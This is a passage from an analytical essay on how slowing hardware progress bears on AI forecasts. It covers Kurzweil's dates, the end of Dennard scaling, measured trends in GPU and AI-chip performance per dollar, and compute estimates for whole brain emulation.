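AI then advanced through neural networks whose designers did not copy a scanned brain, a route that neither man had considered the most promising. Allen had thought AI built from scratch was unlikely to progress rapidly. Kurzweil had called reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario", although in 2001 he also described training large neural networks to understand language and then letting them read the world's literature. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century. His description of that training fits later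 language models better than his account of brain scanning does.

### Testing the claim that a new technology will arrive

The claim that some new technology will replace silicon cannot be refuted if it has no deadline. If nanotubes fail, a believer can wait for optical computing, and then for something not yet invented. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to say what counts as a new technology, when it must arrive and how much improvement it must bring.

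Kurzweil supplied some of this. In the Edge piece, Kurzweil expected the move into three dimensions in ten or fifteen years, which means by about 2018. In late 2007, Kurzweil (2007) said that Intel's engineers were confident of three-dimensional molecular computing and that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market the following year. But he did not keep to one definition. In another Edge piece, he described the sixth paradigm as massively parallel computing in three dimensions, which leaves open what the circuits are made of. His claim thus has several versions, with different results by 2026:

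| Version of the claim | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nanotubes or other molecular circuits replace silicon | Failed: the leading processors still use silicon |
| Circuits move into the third dimension | Succeeded for memory, but processors still do nearly all their arithmetic in one layer of transistors |
| Speed per dollar follows the 2001 formula | Failed by a wide margin |
| Speed per dollar keeps growing exponentially, at whatever rate | Still holding |

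One of Kurzweil's defenders, writing in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Proof that The End of Moore's Law is Not The End* (2014), was encouraged by the success in memory but conceded that AI would be unlikely to match people by 2029 if it depended on Moore's law. Intel had delayed its newest chips, and a six-year-old computer could still run current programs with few problems, which would not have been true a decade earlier. The author thought software improvements and specialised graphics chips had hidden the slowdown from most users.

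The proposed solution was the Samsung 850 Pro, a solid-state drive already on sale. Its memory cells had features 42 nanometres wide, compared with 19 nanometres in competing flat chips, so each cell took up about 4.9 times as much area (42²/19²). Samsung made up for this by stacking 32 layers of cells, and the author expected the company to move to 64 layers and then 128.

Flash memory had really moved into the third dimension, but it stores data and does not calculate, so a cheaper drive does not make a processor perform more operations per second. Stacking is also much easier for memory, because most memory cells are idle at any moment, whereas the transistors in a busy processor switch constantly and produce heat that has to escape through the layers above. A commenter on the Slashdot summary raised the heat problem in 2019. The commenter thought stacking might provide three or four more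 generations of improvement, but could not imagine another twenty like those that flat silicon had delivered. If each generation doubles the number of layers, four generations need 16 times as many, while twenty need about a million times as many.

Stacked memory still helps AI indirectly, because a processor can only work on data that reaches it in time. It is evidence that engineers can build chips in three dimensions, but only weak evidence that doing so will restore the old rate of progress in computation.

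Specialised AI chips are better evidence for Kurzweil, at least on his preferred measure, speed per dollar. He chose it because it reflects better design as well as smaller transistors. In 2001 he predicted that hardware made for neural network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper to use than ordinary processors, a saving he equated to about six years of progress. AI chips do perform many more of these calculations per dollar than general-purpose chips, so they helped keep speed per dollar rising.

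These AI chips still belong to the fifth paradigm, though, because they are silicon integrated circuits built with the same manufacturing methods as other advanced chips. Much of their advantage comes from replacing circuits that AI does not need with arithmetic units, a change designers can make only once. Further gains have to come from simpler arithmetic, better design, faster memory or smaller transistors. By Kurzweil's own account of S-curves, specialisation postpones the flattening of the fifth paradigm, but another paradigm still has to replace it.

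### Kurzweil's dates since 2024

In June 2024, shortly before *The Singularity Is Nearer* was published, Kurzweil told the radio host Ira Flatow that he was keeping both his dates: 2029 for human-level AI, which would "probably" come sooner, and 2045 for the Singularity (Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). The book gives the same dates, according to the International Business Times.

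He also still argued from price-performance. He told Flatow that one constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at his latest data point. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, although his two figures give about 19 quadrillion. By either figure, speed per dollar doubled about every 18 or 19 months on average.

In 2001 Kurzweil had stressed that the trend curved upwards on a logarithmic graph, but in 2024 he called it "an absolutely straight line". By his latest figure, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. His 2001 formula gave about 80 times as much for 2023, or somewhat less after adjusting for inflation. On the straight line, $1,000 would not buy the computing power he originally estimated for the brain until the mid-2030s, more than a decade later than he had forecast.

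His estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI had fallen too. In the interview he put it at about a trillion calculations per second, a twenty-thousandth of his 2001 figure. If he meant a trillion in total, then by his own numbers it cost about $7 in 2024, and the price curve doesn't explain why he chose 2029. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, which his straight line reaches around 2028. That would explain why he said the trend was right on track. At that price, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still only a twentieth of his 2001 estimate for the brain.

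Despite these discrepancies, the disappointing progress in hardware does not rule out human-level AI by 2029. Even at the higher 2001 estimate, a laboratory could have bought a brain's worth of computation in 2024 for about $150,000, a small expense for a company that trains AI. With three years to go, the date depends much more on software.

The 2045 date is harder to defend on Kurzweil's original grounds, because the steady exponential growth in his data is too slow to produce the billionfold gain in about 12 to 15 years that his 2005 calculation required. In 2024 he described the Singularity mainly as a merger of human brains with computers in the cloud, and the International Business Times quotes him as expecting to "expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045". He told Flatow that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. At that pace, speed per dollar would rise about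 two-millionfold between 2024 and 2045. At the average pace in his own data since 1939, it would rise only about 12,000-fold, and the rest of the millionfold gain would have to come from larger budgets or better methods.

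## How much hardware progress slowed, 2004 to 2020

Between 2004 and 2020 the main hardware trends slowed by very different amounts. Clock speeds almost stopped rising, and single processors improved less each year. Transistor density kept growing, but more slowly. The price of computation, on which Moravec and Kurzweil had based their predicted dates, fell much more slowly than before, until chips built for AI made up part of the shortfall.

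### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The computer architect John Hennessy (2020), in slides on the future of processors, gives the power that a circuit uses as

power = frequency × C × V²

Frequency is the clock speed, V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit has to move for each volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its old size. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage also fall to 70%, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses

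1.43 × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.49

of its old power. It also takes up 0.7² = 0.49 of its old area. A square millimetre therefore holds twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

This stopped working because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a certain threshold voltage. To run it at a lower voltage without slowing it down, engineers have to lower the threshold too, and then more current leaks through while the switch is off. Leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. By the mid-2000s it accounted for a large part of a chip's power, and designers kept the voltage at about one volt. With V fixed, the same shrink gives

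1.43 × 0.7 × 1² = 1

so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many fit into the same area, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Moshe Vardi, in *Is Moore's Party Over?*, dates the turning point to May 2004, when Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because they ran too hot. Later that year, Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second). Its fastest in 2020 could reach 5.3 gigahertz for short periods, a gain of about 2% a year. Between 1986 and 2003, clock speeds had risen by almost 40% a year. Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, date the end of Dennard scaling later, saying that it slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012.

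### Single processors and parallel ones

Designers had also made processors faster by having them work on several instructions at once. In Hennessy and Patterson's example, a modern processor has up to 60 instructions in progress, and about 15 of them are branches, where the next step depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The processor guesses which way each branch will go and starts work on that basis. To waste work no more than 10% of the time, it has to guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, because 0.993¹⁵ is about 0.9. Few general-purpose programs are that predictable. On an Intel Core i7, an average of 19% of the instructions were wasted, along with an even larger share of the energy. This waste left designers little room to extend the technique once power was the main constraint.

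Hennessy and Patterson's benchmark series for single processors shows the combined effect. Performance rose by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from then until 2011, 12% a year until 2015, and 3.5% a year after that. The time it took performance to double therefore grew from 20 months to 20 years.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. How much this helps depends on the program. According to Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of the work has to happen one step at a time, then n cores speed the program up by a factor of

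1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 64 cores, a program with 1% sequential work runs about 39 times as fast as on one core, but one with 10% sequential work runs only about 9 times as fast. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which can be split very efficiently across many cores. AI therefore lost much less than ordinary software when single processors stopped improving quickly.

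More cores also need more power. Even at a fixed clock speed, shrinking transistors without lowering the voltage raises the heat per square millimetre by 43% each generation. If the cooling system cannot remove more heat, only about 70% of the transistors can run at once after one generation, and about half after two. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues predicted that it would make up 21% of a chip at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Vardi took their work to mean that even highly parallel programs might gain less than 20% with each new generation of products, though he noted that experts still disagreed about such predictions.

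Chips for data centres did much better than that, partly because their buyers were willing to pay for more power and cooling. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the power rating of Nvidia's best data-centre chip at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. The dark silicon argument applies most strongly to phones and laptops, whose makers cannot raise the power limit in this way.

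In the 2011 report *The Future of Computing Performance*, a US National Research Council committee saw no way to keep performance growing except parallel computing. It warned that programmers still had no good general method for writing parallel software.

Supercomputers were parallel already, so their record gives some idea of how far extra processors could compensate. The TOP500 is a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Their combined speed rose from about 1.1 × 10¹² operations per second in June 1993 to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ in June 2013, or about 84% a year. Over the next seven years it rose only tenfold, or about 39% a year, and it kept roughly that pace from 2020 to 2024. But these totals would also grow more slowly if laboratories spent less or kept their machines longer, so the chips may not account for the whole slowdown.

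### Density kept rising, but behind schedule

Hennessy and Patterson estimate that by 2018 Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore had predicted, and that the shortfall began around 2000. If so, the number of transistors per chip doubled about every three and a half years over that period, instead of every two.

Intel's worst delays came late in the period. Its 14-nanometre manufacturing process arrived in 2014, about a year late. In July 2015 the company's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that a new generation was taking closer to two and a half years than two. The 10-nanometre process, which Intel had planned for about 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. By Intel's count, it fitted 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as the 14-nanometre process. Over the five years between the two processes, that is a doubling about every three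 and a half years.

Some of this delay was Intel's own doing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, began volume production with a comparable process in 2018 and with a denser one in 2020. Intel's delay shows that the work had become harder, but it is weak evidence that the whole industry had reached a limit.

The semiconductor industry's planners expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2021. They made this prediction in the 2015 edition of their international roadmap, the last in a series that went back to the 1990s, because they thought smaller transistors would no longer be worth the cost. They expected manufacturers to build upwards after that. The forecast was about transistor dimensions. Even after those stop shrinking, manufacturers can raise density by changing the transistor's shape or packing the wiring more tightly.

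By 2018, cost had driven most manufacturers out of leading-edge chipmaking. In August of that year GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, which left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC at the leading edge. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) counts 25 such companies at the start of the millennium. It puts the price of a new plant at $7 billion, with roughly as much again to design a new generation of chips and get it into production. A company gives up when it cannot sell enough chips to recover those sums, which can happen long before physics rules out a smaller transistor. The remaining companies also gain the customers of those that leave, so an exit does not by itself slow the leaders.

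Transistor density in leading-edge chips kept rising. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre and its A100 of 2020 has about 66 million, a fivefold gain in seven and a half years, or a doubling about every three years. The H100 of 2022 has about 98 million. People who said during the 2010s that Moore's law was over had evidence that density was behind schedule, but not that it had stopped rising.

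### AI Impacts measures the price of computation

Forecasters kept using the old rate of price decline through most of the 2010s, and few checked whether it still held. Katja Grace did, in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017). Computation had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but by her figures the same drop was now taking about twelve years.

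The comparison needed more precise data than earlier studies had used. A chart covering fifteen orders of magnitude is still informative if each point is wrong by a factor of ten, but an error that large would hide any change over five years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) describes two datasets on graphics processing units (GPUs), which at the time offered more computation per dollar than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented machines.

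The first set came mostly from Wikipedia and covered Nvidia and AMD chips, as well as Intel's Xeon Phi processors. It combined each chip's launch price with its theoretical peak speed, which manufacturers calculate from the design and real programs rarely reach. Speed is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. The cheapest hardware had improved by between roughly threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, which is equivalent to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

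The other set came from PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark results. AI Impacts used old copies of its list of the best-value GPUs, with the prices at the time each copy was saved. To avoid errors and unusual bargains, it tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 chips on the list instead of the best one. Performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

A tenfold gain in four years is about 78% a year, and a tenfold gain in twelve years is about 21%. A forecaster whose prediction required computation to become a thousand times cheaper would have expected to wait 12 years at the old rate and 36 at the new one. How large the slowdown looks depends on the baseline. The four-year figure comes from a 25-year period. Over 75 years, a tenfold gain had taken about eight years, so the recent pace looks only moderately slow against the longer record.

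Grace called the result tentative. The sources contradicted one another, and fixing one error tended to reveal several more. AI Impacts warned that people who look for mistakes only when a result seems unbelievable will end up with results they find believable. Neither dataset showed progress slowing during the years it covered. Progress was slow from the start in both, so the evidence for a slowdown comes entirely from comparing them with older studies that measured other kinds of hardware.

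Grace also noticed that computation in her data often looked cheaper than the old trend implied, even though its price was falling more slowly. She suggested that the researchers might have converted badly between measures or missed a period of faster growth. A switch from ordinary processors to GPUs could produce such a period, because buyers who switched got a large gain at once. A study that compares GPUs only with other GPUs leaves out that gain.

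Asya Bergal repeated the exercise with better data in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). She compared launch prices with the prices resellers charged over time, both adjusted for inflation. She trusted the resellers' prices more because launch prices miss the discounts on older chips. Those resale prices came from PassMark, which had 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. Bergal removed the cheapest 5% in each period, since a brief discount on a handful of chips would not affect AI research, and fitted a curve to the cheapest chips that remained. She also had a larger dataset from price-comparison sites, but used it only as a check because it contained too many errors.

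She also separated three kinds of arithmetic. Single precision stores each number in 32 bits, and half precision stores it in 16, which is less exact but good enough for much of the work in neural networks. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. In 2017 Nvidia began to sell chips with special circuits, called Tensor Cores, for this operation.

| Kind of arithmetic | Years per tenfold gain, launch prices | Years per tenfold gain, market prices | Bergal's overall estimate |
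|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 17 |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The single-precision figures start in 2007 for launch prices and 2011 for market prices. The other figures start in 2014 or 2015 because earlier GPUs had no hardware for half precision. Cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but this explains little of the slow progress, because the tenfold gain still takes 16 years if the single-precision data stop at the end of 2016.

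For AI, the bottom row matters most, and it shows hardly any slowdown from the old four-year pace. But Bergal doubted that such rapid progress reflected a fundamental improvement, because chip designers were giving more of each GPU to half-precision arithmetic, a change they could not keep repeating. Her market prices also came from a single source that covered only three retailers, Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and a laboratory that orders thousands of chips may pay quite different prices.

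Later work found faster progress even without the special circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a tenfold gain in about eight years. Bergal's single-precision results imply a doubling about every 3.8 years at launch prices and 5.1 years at market prices. Part of the difference comes from method, because Epoch AI fitted its trend to all the chips while Bergal followed those that were cheapest for their performance, and the average can improve faster than the best. For the 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years.

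Hardware prices therefore fell more slowly compared with the quarter century before 2017, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's data show no slowdown compared with the 75-year record.

### A fast lane and a slow lane

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth offer an economic explanation for the difference between AI chips and other processors. They argue that for decades almost everyone used the same kind of general-purpose chip, and that its sales paid for improvements, which attracted new users, whose purchases funded more.

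When general-purpose chips were improving quickly, it rarely made sense to design a specialised one. Suppose a company builds a chip that does a particular job ten times as fast as a general-purpose chip of the same price. If general-purpose chips gain 48% a year in performance per dollar, they catch up in about six years. If they gain 10% a year, they need 24 years, and the company has four times as long to recover its design costs. Thompson and Spanuth report that, in official US price statistics, general-purpose chips gained 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and less than 10% a year after 2008.

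The official figures probably exaggerate the drop. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that in the mid-2000s Intel's list prices stopped tracking what customers paid, and that quality-adjusted prices kept falling quickly. Thompson and Spanuth's argument holds even if the drop was smaller, since any slowdown in general-purpose chips makes a specialised chip worth building in more cases.

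Each user who switches takes money away from general-purpose chips, which then improve even more slowly, giving other users a reason to switch. Computing splits into a "fast lane" of jobs that get powerful custom chips and a "slow lane" of jobs that do not. A job can end up in the slow lane because it has too few users to pay for a new chip design, or because its calculations do not suit a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth compare this with the electric motor. In the 1910s an American company sold an $11.50 home motor that could drive a sewing machine or other appliances. But powerful motors stayed expensive, and manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each appliance.

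Hardware for neural networks kept improving quickly because they need enormous numbers of simple, identical calculations and many companies want to run them, which makes specialised processors worthwhile. Thompson and Spanuth point out that neural networks could not compete with other methods of image recognition until researchers moved them to such processors. The speed of a laptop is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of AI.

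The split could still slow AI indirectly. Thompson and Spanuth worried that it would slow progress across computing as a whole, because all types of chips depend on the same costly factories. So far, demand for AI chips has been more than enough to keep those factories advancing. By Epoch AI's figures, inflation-adjusted spending on the leading AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The cycle of sales and improvement that once drove general-purpose chips now drives AI chips, and it will weaken if AI companies cut their orders.

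### AI chips since 2020

Several groups have since measured progress in AI hardware alone. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gave Epoch AI's estimate at the time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports instead that costs fell by 30% a year, which implies faster progress. If the price of a calculation falls by 30%, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43%.

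Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, because most AI work runs on them. Across 102 models from 2007 to 2025, half-precision speed rose by 62.3% a year and launch prices by 14.8% a year. Performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year at half precision and 31.3% at single precision. They did not adjust for inflation; doing so would add three or four percentage points to each figure.

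Much of the half-precision gain came from a single design change, the addition of half-precision hardware. Early GPUs had none, so the researchers used their single-precision speed instead. Half-precision circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 then raised performance about tenfold. Growth of 40.8% a year compounds to about 470-fold over 18 years. Without the tenfold jump, the gain would be about 47-fold, or roughly 24% a year. This rough calculation suggests that the underlying pace was closer to the slow figures from AI Impacts than the headline rate implies.

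Nvidia's supporters often cite "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a much faster trend in which AI performance roughly doubles every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares old chips doing 16-bit arithmetic with new ones doing 4-bit arithmetic, and that the resulting rate is nearly twice what they find. Using fewer bits does help in practice, as long as the neural network still works. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 gives about an eightfold gain. But there is little or no room to go below 4 bits, so designers cannot repeat that gain.

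Epoch AI's newest series avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. The series also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so a cheap chip that few people buy has little influence. By this measure, the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 rose about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives 49% as the current rate.

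At 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes almost six years. That is about twice as fast as Grace's estimate for the 2010s, but slower than the old pace of tenfold every four years, which is faster than the top of the confidence interval. It is also far slower than the doubling every five or six months that Kurzweil's 2045 calculation required.

Three years is a short period for measuring a trend, especially one that moves in jumps, because the result depends heavily on when the period ends. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year, and considers the Blackwell chips a continuation of that trend rather than an acceleration.

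The price data are also inconsistent. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, but Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturers. If AI developers buy more of these in-house chips, measured performance per dollar rises even when no chip has improved. Companies that make their own chips do save money, but only once, when they stop paying Nvidia's margin.

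All these figures also use theoretical peak speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrive from memory fast enough. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its memory rose by only 22.6% a year, while its peak speed for half-precision arithmetic rose by 62.3%. Programs limited by that rate have therefore sped up much less than peak speed has.

The table converts the main measurements to annual growth rates where possible. The price figures come from studies that used different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

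| Trend | Earlier rate | Rate in the 2010s | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Almost 40% a year (1986–2003) | About 2% a year (2004–2020) | No comparable figure |
| Single-processor performance | 52% a year (1986–2003) | 12% a year (2011–2015), then 3.5% (2015–2018) | No comparable figure |
| Transistor density | Doubling every 2 years (Moore's 1975 forecast) | Doubling about every 3 years (Nvidia, 2012–2020) | Up by about half (Nvidia, 2020–2022) |
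| Combined speed of the TOP500 | About 84% a year (1993–2013) | About 39% a year (2013–2020) | About 40% a year (2020–2024) |
| Performance per dollar, general-purpose chips | 48% a year (2000–2004) | Under 10% a year, by official statistics | No comparable figure |
| Performance per dollar, GPUs at single precision | 78% a year (all hardware, about 1992–2017) | About 15% a year (2011–2020) | 31% a year (Nvidia, average for 2007–2025) |
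| Performance per dollar, arithmetic for AI | 78% a year (all hardware, about 1992–2017) | About 58% a year (2015–2020) | 49% a year (2023–2025) |

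## Brain emulation, the forecast most exposed to a hardware slowdown

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. Programmers working on other kinds of AI can look for methods that need less computing power, but people emulating a brain have much less freedom to do so because the brain determines how many parts the model has and how fast they change. If computers can't handle that many parts, the project has to wait for better hardware, spend more money or run the model slowly.

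### Why shortcuts save less

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's standard roadmap, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which has to produce that behaviour through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

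The amount of computation is roughly

number of parts × operations per update × updates per second.

A programmer can simplify part of an emulated brain only if the missing detail doesn't affect the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers have it, since an engineer can reproduce what a program does from its bits without modelling the currents in the wires. Nobody knows at what level of detail, if any, the brain has it. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

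They describe a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), about as many as they assume for a human brain. It ran on only 27 processors and took 50 days to compute one second of brain activity. The program generated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. An emulation couldn't use this method, because it has to reproduce the connections of one particular brain.

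Sandberg and Bostrom thought new algorithms might drastically reduce the computation needed to update each part of an emulated brain, but they did not include such gains in their forecast dates.

### The price of each level of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed for eight of them, then extrapolated two price trends to find when $1 million would buy enough hardware to run a human brain in real time. Computation became ten times cheaper every 6.4 years in the cautious trend, for ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years in the optimistic one, for supercomputers.

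| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, cautious trend | Year, optimistic trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
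| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to require level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computation as level 4, a difference of 45 years on the cautious trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. On the cautious trend, meeting that date would take a budget of $1 billion, which brings each date forward by about 19 years.

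The optimistic dates appear to contain a mistake. They fit a starting point of 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, which was the speed of the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos, a machine that cost about $100 million. The roadmap's own formula for supercomputer prices implies that $1 million would buy only a hundredth of that speed. Starting from the lower speed moves the optimistic dates about seven years later, to 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5.

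All these dates are very sensitive to the price trend. On the cautious trend, $1 million bought about 2.3 × 10¹² operations per second in 2007, so level 5 required a further gain of about 9.6 factors of ten. Suppose each factor of ten takes 12 years, the pace Grace reported in 2017. The following is arithmetic, not a published forecast:

- At the roadmap's pace: 2007 + 9.6 × 6.4 years = 2068
- At Grace's pace: 2007 + 9.6 × 12 years = 2122

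The slowdown delays brain emulation by about 32 years at level 4, 54 years at level 5 and about 71 years at level 6. The delay grows because emulation at higher levels needs more computation.

But Grace measured graphics chips, which were already much cheaper per operation than the computers behind the cautious trend. Sandberg and Bostrom mention in a footnote that some people put consumer graphics chips at $0.20 per billion operations per second, or about 2,000 times cheaper. If an emulation could use such chips efficiently, $1 million would buy level 5 around 2083 even at Grace's pace, so switching to them would cancel most of the delay.

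A permanent ceiling would be worse than a slow trend. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study that found heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and projected that existing technology would ultimately reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations per second. That is enough for level 4 but at least ten times too slow for level 5. A project could accept an emulation that ran at a tenth of normal speed, but a level 6 emulation would run at least 10,000 times slower than normal. Sandberg and Bostrom expected new technologies to replace silicon before such a ceiling mattered, and they thought weaker demand or more expensive factories were more likely to end exponential growth.

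### Shulman and Yudkowsky on the end of Moore's law

In January 2013 Carl Shulman, Sandberg's co-author on the 2010 paper about a software-limited singularity, discussed such a ceiling with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They were commenting on *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (ahartell, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong. Shulman wrote that his median date for roughly human-level AI, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress, was near the end of the century, but he called the estimate neither stable nor solid. When Yudkowsky later asked for a figure, Shulman averaged his recent predictions and got 2083.

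Shulman pointed out that AI had taken 60 years to get as far as it had, with Moore's law helping throughout, and he expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century. He thought emulation was unlikely to bring the date forward much, because it was "very demanding of hardware technology" and required far better models of the brain.

Yudkowsky was surprised because he expected emulations before 2100. He listed what he would have to believe if he learned that human-level AI had arrived only in 2120. Moore's law would have come to a nearly complete halt or slowdown by 2023 to 2033. Academic AI research would have stagnated, machine learning would have levelled off or never become general, nanotechnology would have disappointed, and regulation would have held back biotechnology. Sandberg would also have been wrong about nearly everything about emulation.

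Shulman replied that the halt in Moore's law needed no special explanation. Shrinking features had driven the trend from the beginning, and manufacturers expected to reach atom-sized features at about that time. He called this "a pretty reasonable place for the trend to go awry", but added that it would not be surprising if the trend continued for some time.

Yudkowsky's list is persuasive about AI in general, because AI would arrive late only if every faster route failed. It is less persuasive about emulation, which needs hardware, scanning and neuroscience, so a halt in hardware progress alone could stop it. The items on his list are also related, since a weak economy would slow chip development, nanotechnology and academic research together. By 2026, three years into his window, the near-complete halt had not happened.

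### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Shulman had cited an early simulation by Sandberg in which the dates for emulation centred on about 2075. Sandberg published a full version in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, in this case 100,000 times. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met: affordable hardware, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model.

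| Input | How Sandberg drew it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5), with a spread of about one level |
| Computing budget | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely |
| Computation per dollar | An S-curve fitted to a random sample of historical data |
| Scanning | Large-scale work starts within 30 years and typically takes about another ten |
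| Neuroscience | Starts at the same time as scanning, with a much wider spread of 30 years |

The model uses an S-curve to allow for hardware levelling off. Each run fits a new curve, so the ceiling varies between runs. The 90% interval for computation per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. If the ceiling in a run is too low for that run's level of detail and budget, emulation never arrives in that run.

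Sandberg also tried an older dataset compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version with steady exponential growth and no ceiling.

| Version | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main dataset | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, because growth never stops |

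The median dates cover only the runs that reach emulation. With the Nordhaus data, half of those runs finish by 2059, but about three quarters of all runs never reach emulation, which is the model's most pessimistic result.

In the main version, hardware arrives last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware arrives last, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals. When neuroscience arrives last, emulation can come suddenly, with far more computing power already available than it needs.

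Counterintuitively, removing the ceiling delays the predicted date of emulation by about 50 years, because the two types of curve fit the historical data differently. The S-curves fit a speedup after 2000 and extend it until they flatten, while the exponential must fit the whole record with a single, slower rate. Both main datasets date from 2006 or earlier, so they include none of the slow progress in prices that AI Impacts later measured. Sandberg himself wanted newer data.

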